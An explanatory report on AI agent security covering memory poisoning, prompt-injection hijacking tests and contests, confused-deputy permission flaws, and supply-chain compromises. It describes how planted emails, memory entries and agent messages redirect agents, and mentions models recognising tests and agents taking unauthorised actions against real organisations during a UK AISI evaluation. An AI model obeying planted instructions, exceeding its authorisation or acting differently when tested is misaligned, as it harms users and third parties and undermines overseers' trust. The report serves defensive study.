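Vendors' figures can be even higher. Forkast cites a BlueRock Security finding that 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers were "potentially vulnerable" to server-side request forgery alone. *Exposed by Design* reports that live tests of 414 servers found 68 reportable flaws of all kinds, and one server can have several. Potentially vulnerable code is much more common than flaws confirmed on running systems.

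*Exposed by Design* also found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting software access to an account. Some may not need it, because they provide public data such as weather reports or use a different login method. The 687 tool instances that offered to run system commands with no access controls are harder to excuse. Between two rounds of measurement, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. The researchers take this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, though short-lived experiments would produce the same pattern.

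All these studies count each server equally, regardless of how many people use it. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. A company that uses five servers from large suppliers therefore learns little about its own exposure from a registry-wide average. The study also found that many servers rely on the same few components, so a flaw in one of those could matter more than hundreds of flaws in abandoned projects.

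### Packages, model files, skills and extensions

Developers build agents largely from other people's software, and an attacker who can alter a component can reach everyone who installs it. The Security Interest Group lists among its concerns packages whose names closely resemble popular ones, dependencies not fixed to a particular version, and files with no digital signature to show who made them. Registries may not catch these problems. Li and Gao found that weak vetting and ownership checks let attackers publish malicious servers or take over existing ones.

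Model files carry two separate risks. The first is that loading a file can run an attacker's code, which is possible with the pickle-based formats developers have often used to distribute models. Newer formats such as safetensors remove this risk by storing only the model's numbers and some descriptive data. The second is that the model itself may contain a deliberate backdoor, which is possible even in a safe format because the format doesn't show how the model was trained.

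A shared skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An attacker can hide harmful content in the scripts or the instructions, and a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss harmful instructions written in prose. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside data may also help less here, because the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it.

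Extensions add features to another program, such as a code editor, and often have access to everything the developer is working on. Amazon's June 2026 bulletin on its coding tools covered a flaw that could let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically. A developer only had to open a malicious project and accept the prompt to trust it.

The year before, an attacker had put malicious code into an official release of Amazon's coding extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (July 23, 2025) traces the compromise to an access token with inappropriate permissions in the settings of the extension's build system. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository. The release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which customers received through the normal channel.

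Amazon's engineers found that a syntax error had stopped the code from working, and the company reported no changes to customers' systems. It revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-8217. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the added code in its entry *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) as "inert" and designed to call the command-line version of Amazon's agent. It rates the severity as medium, at 5.1 out of 10.

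That score applies to the code as shipped. Without the attacker's mistake, the same weakness in Amazon's release process could have led to far more damage. Checking that the update came from Amazon would not have helped, because Amazon did release it. Customers who installed updates promptly got the malicious version first. Pinning an older version would have kept it out, but customers who pin also have to notice when a later release fixes something.

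## Exposure through memory, permissions and other agents

A hostile email usually stops affecting an agent when the conversation ends, because the software starts the next conversation with a fresh prompt. But many agents have long-term memory, and anything an agent saves from the email can return to its prompt weeks later, even if the employee who received the email has deleted it or never opened it.

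### What agents store and when they read it back

In a post on attempts to manipulate this memory, Microsoft (2026) lists users' preferences, details of past projects and explicit instructions, such as always to reply formally, among the things assistants store. Some agents also save procedures for repeating a task. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, consider procedures a more damaging target than facts, because the agent follows them step by step. They identify four ways in which an agent comes to write something to memory:

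- Text in the prompt tells the agent to remember something, and it does.
- The developer's standing instructions ask the agent to save whatever seems important, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The conversation ends or grows too long, and the model summarises it for storage.
- The agent finishes a task and turns what it did into a procedure for next time.

Outside text can influence all four because it is in the same prompt as the user's words. The software typically saves entries without any check. Memory poisoning exploits this to get false or hostile text into the store, where it can affect later sessions.

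Agents also differ in how they read memory. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls for it. Dash and colleagues attacked both agents, running them on the same model. Hermes stored the hostile content in 66.7% of tests and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Once stored, the content affected a follow-up session 64.7% of the time in Hermes and 17.4% in OpenClaw. Combining the two rates for each type of attack gives an overall success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Frequent saving and automatic recall help an agent with long projects, but they also made Hermes much easier to poison.

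Information saved to an agent's memory often loses any record of who wrote it. In a test described in *ZoneClaw* (2026), an unprotected OpenClaw agent read an inbox and saved an outsider's false claim about email routing alongside three useful facts, with nothing to mark the claim as less reliable. In a later session, the agent treated the claim as established procedure and added the attacker as a recipient of an outgoing email.

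### A controlled study of memory poisoning

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a single hostile entry keeps affecting an agent. The researchers built 155 sequences of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and ran them with five open-source memory systems. Each task had its own session, so only memory could carry text from one task to the next. The simulated attacker acted only once, adding a hostile instruction to the result of one tool call in the first session. The attacker could not change the user's requests, the developer's instructions, the memory software or any later result. This is roughly the power of someone who can send one email that the agent is certain to read.

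The table gives results for 93 sequences, each limited to one kind of work and run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A run counts as a successful attack if the agent pursued the attacker's aim in at least one later session.

| Memory system | Stored the plain text | Later success, plain text | Later success, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
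| Graphiti | 98.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, so most of the difference arose after storage. A-MEM returned the text in 90% of later sessions and Graphiti in 33%, partly because Graphiti's search returns extracted facts and can omit the original text. Even when a system returned the plain text, the model acted on it at most about a quarter of the time.

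Counting an attack as successful if it worked in at least one session favours the attacker, because a sequence could give them up to 35 chances. The plain text succeeded in 8% to 21% of individual sessions. The optimised text assumes a better-equipped attacker, because a second model rewrote it repeatedly using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs. An attacker could realistically do this against open-source memory software, which anyone can install and test, but would find it harder against a closed product.

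A memory that already holds a lot of ordinary material gives some protection. Yang and colleagues repeated the sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, this time starting with about 50 harmless conversations in memory. Every system returned the hostile text less often than it had without that history. The attack's success rate fell to zero on Letta but was still 45.2% on Memora.

The hostile text also spread within memory. When an agent acted on it, the record of that session could become a new entry with the same content. Among sessions that retrieved the plain text, 18% to 40% got it at least partly from these later entries, compared with 37% to 63% for the optimised text. Deleting the original entry may therefore not remove the hostile text from memory.

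Whether a poisoned memory entry matters later depends heavily on what the user asks. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models against an attacker who controlled only a document. The memory system returned 94% to 98% of the entries meant to change an agent's actions when the new request was on a related subject, but only 13% to 18% when it was not. These figures suggest that related tasks are the bigger worry, although TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent trusts a planted fact in unrelated tasks weeks later.

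Pulipaka and colleagues also found that a model can resist saving malicious entries to memory but fail to resist acting on them. When the model decided what to save, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of the entries aimed at agent actions, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5. But when the researchers placed such an entry in Sonnet's prompt during a related task, it acted on the entry 60% of the time.

Outside the laboratory, most known attempts to plant instructions in an assistant's memory are marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt that told it, among other things, to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, and Microsoft didn't measure how many attempts worked. Still, this is better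 evidence of actual use than exists for the data theft in EchoLeak or SalesBleed.

As with email, filters struggle with false claims that contain no instructions. Dash and colleagues tried four injection filters, and the best caught 84% of attacks with recognisable instructions or triggers and 43% of those without. They recommend checking what the agent is about to save, and recording where it came from, instead of relying on checks of incoming text.

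### The confused deputy

An agent's permissions determine how much harm a poisoned memory or a hostile email can do. The problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) dates the incident to 1977.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that had permission to write to its own directory so it could keep usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, and the billing information was lost.

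Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler, which "runs with authority stemming from two sources", its owner and its user, having no way to specify which it was using. Obvious fixes fail. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into its own directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive one. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

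Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a file name, and no customer would have a capability for the billing file.

### Shared accounts and several users

Suppose a company runs one office assistant for all 200 employees under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The account can open every department's files so that the assistant is useful to everybody. If someone in the warehouse asks for the salary list, the request reaches the file server from an account that is allowed to read the list, even though nobody has injected anything. The server's log will show only that the assistant opened the file, which makes it harder to find out later who asked for it.

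Long-lived credentials make such an account more dangerous. If an access key is valid for a year, anyone who copies it can use it until somebody notices and revokes it, even if the agent needed it for only ten minutes. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, combines these mistakes in a hypothetical case where a purchasing agent runs unattended on a reused service account with broad rights, places orders that break company policy and changes suppliers' bank details. Bradshaw's remedies include making a named person accountable for the agent and limiting its permissions to those its job requires.

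If the assistant instead used each employee's own credentials, the file server would refuse the warehouse employee's request. The stranger's email could still leak the contract, because the employee who received the email was entitled to open that file. To prevent that leak, the assistant would need narrower rights than hers, for example no permission to send files outside the company.

An agent can also pass one user's hostile text to other users through shared memory. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, simulated a hospital records agent whose memory all staff shared. An ordinary user tried to make the agent answer a colleague's question about one patient with another patient's data. With GPT-4o-mini, this worked 62% of the time when the memory started empty and 6.7% of the time when it already held six legitimate entries.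 The models were small and old, and the test used only one pair of patients, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other systems.

### Flaws in Google's Dialogflow CX

Google's Dialogflow CX, which companies use to build chatbots for customer service and similar work, has had confused-deputy flaws. Tenable, a security company, found that some Dialogflow agents' tools ran under the service's own identity, which had broad permissions across Google's cloud. Someone allowed to edit tools could use that identity to run cloud services they had no permission to run. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes a similar problem with webhooks, which are calls from an agent to an outside service. A developer with rights over an agent could gain access to resources across the whole project (a group of cloud resources that a customer manages together). Google fixed the webhook flaw in February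 2025.

*Rogue Agent* (July 7, 2026), a report by the data security company Varonis, describes a flaw in how Google's Dialogflow CX isolated agents from one another. The platform's Code Blocks feature lets developers add their own Python code to an agent. All the agents in a project that used Code Blocks ran this code in one shared environment, which Google managed and customers could not inspect. Varonis found that someone with permission to edit one agent could alter the environment and so affect every other agent in the project that used Code Blocks.

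Such an attacker could have read customers' conversations and made the chatbots send messages of their choosing, including requests to re-enter a password. The customer's logs did not record the change to the environment. Varonis also found that code in the environment could send data to the internet despite a customer's network restrictions and obtain credentials for a Google-managed account with few privileges.

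The attack required permission to edit an agent, so nobody could carry it out remotely without an account, according to The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026). The likely attackers were insiders, contractors and anyone who had stolen a developer's login. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a full fix in June. Varonis knew of no exploitation before the full fix. Both companies advise customers to check past changes to their agents for anything suspicious.

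Even if an administrator had followed good practice and let a contractor edit only one chatbot, the contractor could still have reached the others. Limits on permissions are only as effective as the underlying system's separation between chatbots. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* describes another Dialogflow CX flaw, which Google patched on March 15, 2026. A missing permission check let users with certain roles gain more rights and potentially take over a project.

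### Messages between agents

Agents increasingly give work to other agents, sometimes ones run by other companies. In April 2025, Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for doing this, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance that June. An agent first reads another agent's "card", a file listing that agent's identity, skills, web address and login requirements. It can then send the other agent a task and receive messages and results.

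An agent's operator writes its card. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), the rest of the exchange depends on trusting that card, yet signing it is optional. An agent that reads an unsigned card has little protection against tampering. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that A2A uses established web standards for authentication, but *We Have All the Cards* (2026) adds that authentication is optional too.

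A valid signature on a travel company's agent card shows that the company issued the card and that nobody has changed it since, but the card's claim that the agent finds the cheapest flights may still be false. An attacker who hijacks a genuine agent can also send hostile messages through it, and those messages will come from the right sender with the right credentials.

The receiving agent also needs to check whose authority is behind a request. If the office assistant requests a report from a finance agent on an employee's behalf, and the finance agent checks only that the assistant is genuine, the employee may get a report she has no right to read. This is Hardy's problem with an extra program in the chain, and US work on identity standards for agents also covers it.

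Researchers have shown in tests that hostile instructions can spread from agent to agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces this work from Morris II, an early demonstration of self-copying prompts, to its own tests, in which instructions spread between different agent frameworks without human involvement. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the instructions also persisted in each compromised agent across sessions. An outbreak across many companies is still a prediction, and it would depend on how freely their agents exchange text and save what they receive.

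Ordinary errors could spread in the same way. If one agent shortens "signed, subject to approval by legal" to "signed", the next may release a payment. The worm demonstrations don't measure how often this happens, since they used deliberate attacks.

### Defences and their costs

Least privilege means giving an agent only the rights its task requires, which limits the damage from a hostile email, a poisoned memory or a mistake. But people use agents for tasks nobody has planned in detail, so somebody has to guess the necessary rights in advance. If the guess is too narrow, work stops while an employee asks for more access, and administrators under pressure tend to grant too much. Semgrep, which sells security software, recommends Hardy's capabilities for agents. Capabilities avoid some of this guesswork because a user can hand over access to a single file along with the request, but many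 existing tools would need redesigning. Hardy warned that systems which merely added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both.

Per-user credentials let each service apply its existing rules for that user and leave a usable record of who asked for what. However, every connected tool has to support them, and users have to sign in and renew their access. They are also awkward for an agent that works overnight or on behalf of a whole department. Such an agent may need its own account, with short-lived credentials and narrow rights.

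Isolation keeps one agent's code, or one user's memory, away from another's. Separate environments would have confined the Code Blocks flaw to a single agent, though they require more computing and leave more systems to maintain. Separate memories stop one user from poisoning another's sessions, but the staff in the hospital example shared a memory because their questions were useful to each other. *ZoneClaw* proposes dividing memory into zones so that outside claims do not carry the same authority as the user's own instructions. The software then has to track where each entry came from, even after the model has summarised several sources together.

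Approval prompts can add a further check, but they can fail too, as research described by Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, demonstrates.

Expiry deletes old memories or gives them less weight. This limits how long a poisoned entry can do harm, but users have to repeat legitimate preferences and instructions. Sunil and colleagues combined gradual decay with a trust score for each entry and found the threshold hard to set, because the system rejected every entry when it was too strict and let subtle attacks through when it was too loose. When an agent copies an entry, the copy also needs to keep the original expiry date. Otherwise an agent that acts on a poisoned entry the day before it expires may save the same instruction again with a new date.

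## How government bodies test agents for hijacking

Government institutes in the United States and Britain have helped develop tests of whether a safeguard, such as a filter or narrower permissions, makes an agent harder to hijack. The tester gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an attacker's task in the material the agent has to read, and counts how often the agent carries out the attacker's task.

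### The parts of a test

Much of this testing uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that researchers at ETH Zurich built. Each test case pairs a user's legitimate task with a planted task that serves an attacker. In one example from the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) page about *AgentDojo*, a user planning a trip to Paris asks the agent to check a hotel's ratings and book a room if they are above 4. In another, set in a workplace chat, an attacker wants the agent to send a colleague a link.

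The mailbox, the bank and the booking site are software imitations, so a successful attack moves no real money. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the hostile text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. When the agent stops, ordinary code checks the final state of the simulation, for example whether an email was sent, instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did. AgentDojo also gives agents the planted tasks openly, as if the user had asked for them, because otherwise an agent that couldn't do a task would get credit for resisting the attack.

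Pairing legitimate tasks with planted ones produces many test cases from a small set of tasks. The original *AgentDojo* (2024) had 97 legitimate tasks and 629 security test cases. In the British version, the travel setting alone has 20 legitimate tasks and 7 planted ones, which makes 140 possible pairs. But the cases overlap heavily, so 629 results contain less information than 629 unrelated tests would.

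Testers measure usefulness, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and attack success, the share of planted tasks it completes. They need both because an agent could resist every attack by refusing every request. They also measure usefulness during an attack, because an attack that fails can still disrupt the user's task. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that injections reduced the legitimate work that models completed. It also scored attacks in two ways, and the choice of scorer made a considerable difference. A language model judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

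### The January 2025 study

The US body behind these tests began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on the research described here. Its current NIST web page uses the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its initial hijacking experiments, published in January 2025. Staff tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been released the previous October and was one of the most resistant models on the AgentDojo framework at the time. They spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more serious planted tasks, including running an attacker's program on the user's computer, sending out all the user's cloud files, and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently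 complied with all three kinds of task. NIST has published the extended framework as *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then held a red-teaming exercise with UK AISI, in which testers devised new attacks for this particular model. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed it on a random sample of the office tasks and measured its success rate on others they had held back. The new attacks also succeeded outside the office tasks they were designed for, in the banking, travel and chat settings. The 11% success rate therefore reflected the age of the published attacks as much as the strength of the model.

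CAISI also broke down one of its averages by task. The average success rate across five planted tasks was 57%, but the tasks differed greatly in difficulty and potential damage. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could enable many other attacks. It was much less likely to complete a task that involved stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. A company whose agent cannot run scripts can disregard the script attack, while one that keeps valuable files in the cloud may care about the ransom attack even at a low success rate.

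These are early results for a model now several generations old. Developers now report much lower rates, though on different tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models at average rates between 2.94% and 3.77%. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time against one of the models, Sol. That last figure should be read with caution because the attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which OpenAI had also used to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

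Progress has been less even than these announcements suggest. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. A low rate can also mean the model was too weak to finish the attacker's task.

### The public competition

A few government testers can try only a limited number of ideas, so the institutes have turned to public contests with prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The US institute joined UK AISI as a judge of that contest (Gray Swan, 2025).

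In a later contest focused on indirect prompt injection, 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks on Gray Swan's platform (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored the contest, and CAISI helped with the method of analysis. After the organisers removed exact duplicates, 271,588 attempts against 13 models remained, of which 8,648 succeeded.

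The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent going through email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Code checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

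Participants found at least one successful attack against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37. General ability explained little of the variation. Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a demanding science test, yet the success rate against Kimi was 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model's family and training matter more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model.

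Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models did best. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which protects against favouritism among the attackers but not against scenarios that happen to suit one developer.

Afterwards the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models to test whether they transferred. They mostly transferred in one direction, from better-defended models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in this set that had succeeded against Opus worked on every other model, at rates between 44% and 81%, while none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on well-defended models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that models may differ mainly in how strong an attack has to be, so one strong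 enough for Opus also works on the rest. In either case, testers who collect their attacks from weak models will overestimate how well a strong one is defended.

The 8,648 successes also represent far fewer separate ideas. A single participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical ones, which worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Removing exact duplicates does not catch such variations. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may be the same attack repeated.

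### One model, several success rates

CAISI's 81% and the competition's 0.5% are so far apart partly because they count different things. The 81% is the rate for the testers' best attack, while the 0.5% covers everything participants tried on Opus, including first drafts and bad guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 was also tested in a separate Gray Swan benchmark that used only strong attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Its results show how much the measured rate depends on which attacks are counted.

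| What the testers counted | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% succeeded |
| The 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% succeeded |
| Scenarios in the competition with at least one success | 13 of 37 |
| One attempt with a strong attack, in the separate benchmark | 4.7% succeeded |
| Up to 100 attempts in the same benchmark | 63% succeeded |

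A buyer would think the model almost safe after reading only the first row, but would probably not deploy it after reading the last. The last two rows differ only because the attacker could try again.

### Repeated attempts

If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.5%, that chance is 4.9% after ten attempts and 39.4% after a hundred, and it passes 50% at the 139th attempt. With *p* = 8.5%, it passes 50% at the eighth.

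Here *n* is the number of hostile inputs. An agent may read thousands of emails a day, but nearly all are harmless and don't improve the attacker's chances. A service that blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages keeps *n* small, at least until the attacker changes address. *AgentCanary* (2026), another test framework, points out that even moderate success rates add up to a substantial risk as agents work unattended more often.

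The benchmark results for Opus 4.5 show how badly wrong the formula can be. The third column below uses the measured 4.7% chance per attempt for every case. The fourth assumes that 63% of cases can be broken, with a 7.5% chance per attempt, and that the rest cannot.

| Attempts | Measured | Formula, same *p* everywhere | Formula, two kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
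| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The three measurements fit a model that handles some cases reliably but not others. If a planted task looks out of place next to the user's request, the model will probably refuse it on the second attempt for the same reason as on the first. But three measurements can't establish that the true pattern is this simple, or that the remaining 37% of cases would withstand a thousand attempts.

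CAISI's study shows the same pattern. When the testers made 25 attempts at each of the five planted tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If *p* were 57% in every case, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, yet every attempt failed in about a fifth of the cases. For a given average *p*, any mixture of easy and hard cases makes the result lower than the formula predicts, because extra attempts add nothing in cases where the attack has already succeeded and rarely succeed in the hard ones.

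Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Somebody who studies each refusal and revises the attack will have a higher *p* on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so a formula based on early attempts will give too low a figure. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants as a group did not become much more efficient. For a few models, though, successes rose steeply for a while, and Dziemian and colleagues think this may be when somebody found an effective approach and others reused it.

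For a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, the most useful figure is the measured attack success rate after a realistic number of attempts. VentureBeat reported such figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so whether a model is a good choice can depend on the job.

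### What the tests cannot show about products

The competition tested models without the filters that usually surround them, and its organisers asked suppliers to switch off any that ran by default. This makes for a fair comparison of models, but customers don't use the models in that state. Nobody can work out a product's hijacking rate from its model's rate, because the benefit of safeguards varies widely. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards only reduced the rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

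Participants also knew far more than a real attacker usually would. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. "Upper bound" is slightly too strong, because it accounts for what the attackers knew but not for their skill, and CAISI's experience with AgentDojo shows that better attackers can raise the success rate considerably. The competition also gave each attack only one turn, whereas a real attacker may be able to follow up.

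Other weaknesses lie outside the model. EchoLeak depended on Copilot's search putting a stranger's email into the same prompt as confidential files, and SalesBleed depended on a faulty check of web addresses. A simulated mailbox has neither Microsoft's search nor Salesforce's address check, so a model could pass every test in it and still leak data in the real product. A model could also fail the test but do no harm in a product that blocks the action it requests.

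Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this affect a real choice, in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. These audits examined general behaviour, not hijacking, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how the awareness changes what the model does. If a model is more suspicious of an email because the test's simulated office looks fake, a hijacking test will make it appear safer than it is.

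UK AISI said that participants in a joint agent-testing exercise with other governments' institutes focused on method rather than scores because earlier rounds had found that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Dziemian and colleagues admit that judging each attack once is unreliable, since an attack that worked may fail when repeated. They also note that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, had the lowest attack success rate of the three kinds. They suspect that the less realistic scenarios may have exaggerated the risk, and plan to use real transcripts and working tools for those as well.

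Because attacks go out of date, the organisers keep holding contests, with new scenarios and current models each time. CAISI similarly argues that competitions show what dedicated attackers can find once models have become resistant to known attacks. The organisers published their test software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had failed against closed models. They gave the full set to the two government institutes. Withholding the rest limits misuse but prevents outside researchers from fully repeating the analysis. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

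Testing on live systems would remove some of the doubts about realism, but it can harm people who never agreed to take part. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of agents' hacking skills. The institute had run one security challenge 122 times with several models. Investigators found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, across ten of those runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents took these actions even though nobody had planted a hostile task in the test. A live hijacking test would plant one, and the attack would succeed if the agent carried it out.

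## Government taxonomies and guidance on agent security

Public bodies publish shared vocabularies for attacks, which testers need to compare results, and advice for companies that want to act on those results. Nearly all of this material is voluntary, and most of what deals specifically with agents dates from 2026 or is still in draft.

### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST sets out its main vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), often called AI 100-2. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. The report classifies each attack by the type of system, the stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The table applies this classification to the stranger's email that made the office assistant send out the supplier contract.

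| Basis for sorting | Options | The stolen contract |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Predictive (such as recognising objects in photographs) or generative (producing text, images or other content) | Generative |
| Stage | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy, or enable misuse | Privacy, because company data leaves, and integrity, because the assistant does the attacker's task |
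| Attacker's access | Control of training data, of the model, or of resources the model reads; or the ability to query the model | Control of a resource, the email |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full, partial or minimal | Probably minimal, or partial if the attacker has studied the product |

The attacker's access is the most useful of these for a defender to consider. An attacker with query access enters text into the model directly, as a user does. An attacker with resource control can attack without using the assistant at all, by changing something it will read, and the victim is often the user. Checking employees' logins therefore doesn't protect a company from an attack that arrives in a stranger's email.

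Each class of attack also has an identifier. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and it appears under availability, integrity and privacy because attackers can use it against all three. The stolen contract also fits NISTAML.039, "compromising connected resources", which Vassilev and colleagues illustrate with an email assistant that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox.

The classification does not record how the data got out. EchoLeak and the three ReLeak attacks on Microsoft's Copilot would all get much the same entry, although Microsoft had to block a different route each time. An engineer fixing a product needs to know the route, but someone comparing two sets of test results may not.

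The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so it leaves out some agent failures. A command injection flaw in a file-conversion tool has no class of its own, and neither does a mistake that involves no attacker, such as an assistant confusing two people called Martin.

The 2025 edition has less than a page on the security of agents as such, and describes research on the subject as in its early stages. Its advice has held up, though. Since no defence stops every injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume some will succeed. Designers might use several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted data only through a narrow, well-defined interface. Researchers later proposed the same separation as a fix for EchoLeak.

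In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency says the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. A one-time certificate at release would fit poorly with that approach.

### CAISI's request for information

CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the hijacking tests, asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents. NIST's notice contains 24 questions in five groups, with nine marked as priorities for respondents with limited time. The questions range from threats unique to agents to ways of reversing an agent's unwanted actions. One is about which disclosures about a system could create new vulnerabilities.

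The notice separates hostile data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. Any of these could explain why the office assistant leaked a contract, but they call for different responses. Keeping strangers' text away from the tools would help against a hostile email. It would do little about a model that a dishonest supplier had trained to leak contracts, so the company also needs to vet its supplier. If the model leaked the contract because it found a harmful shortcut, keeping attackers out would not help, since no attacker was involved.

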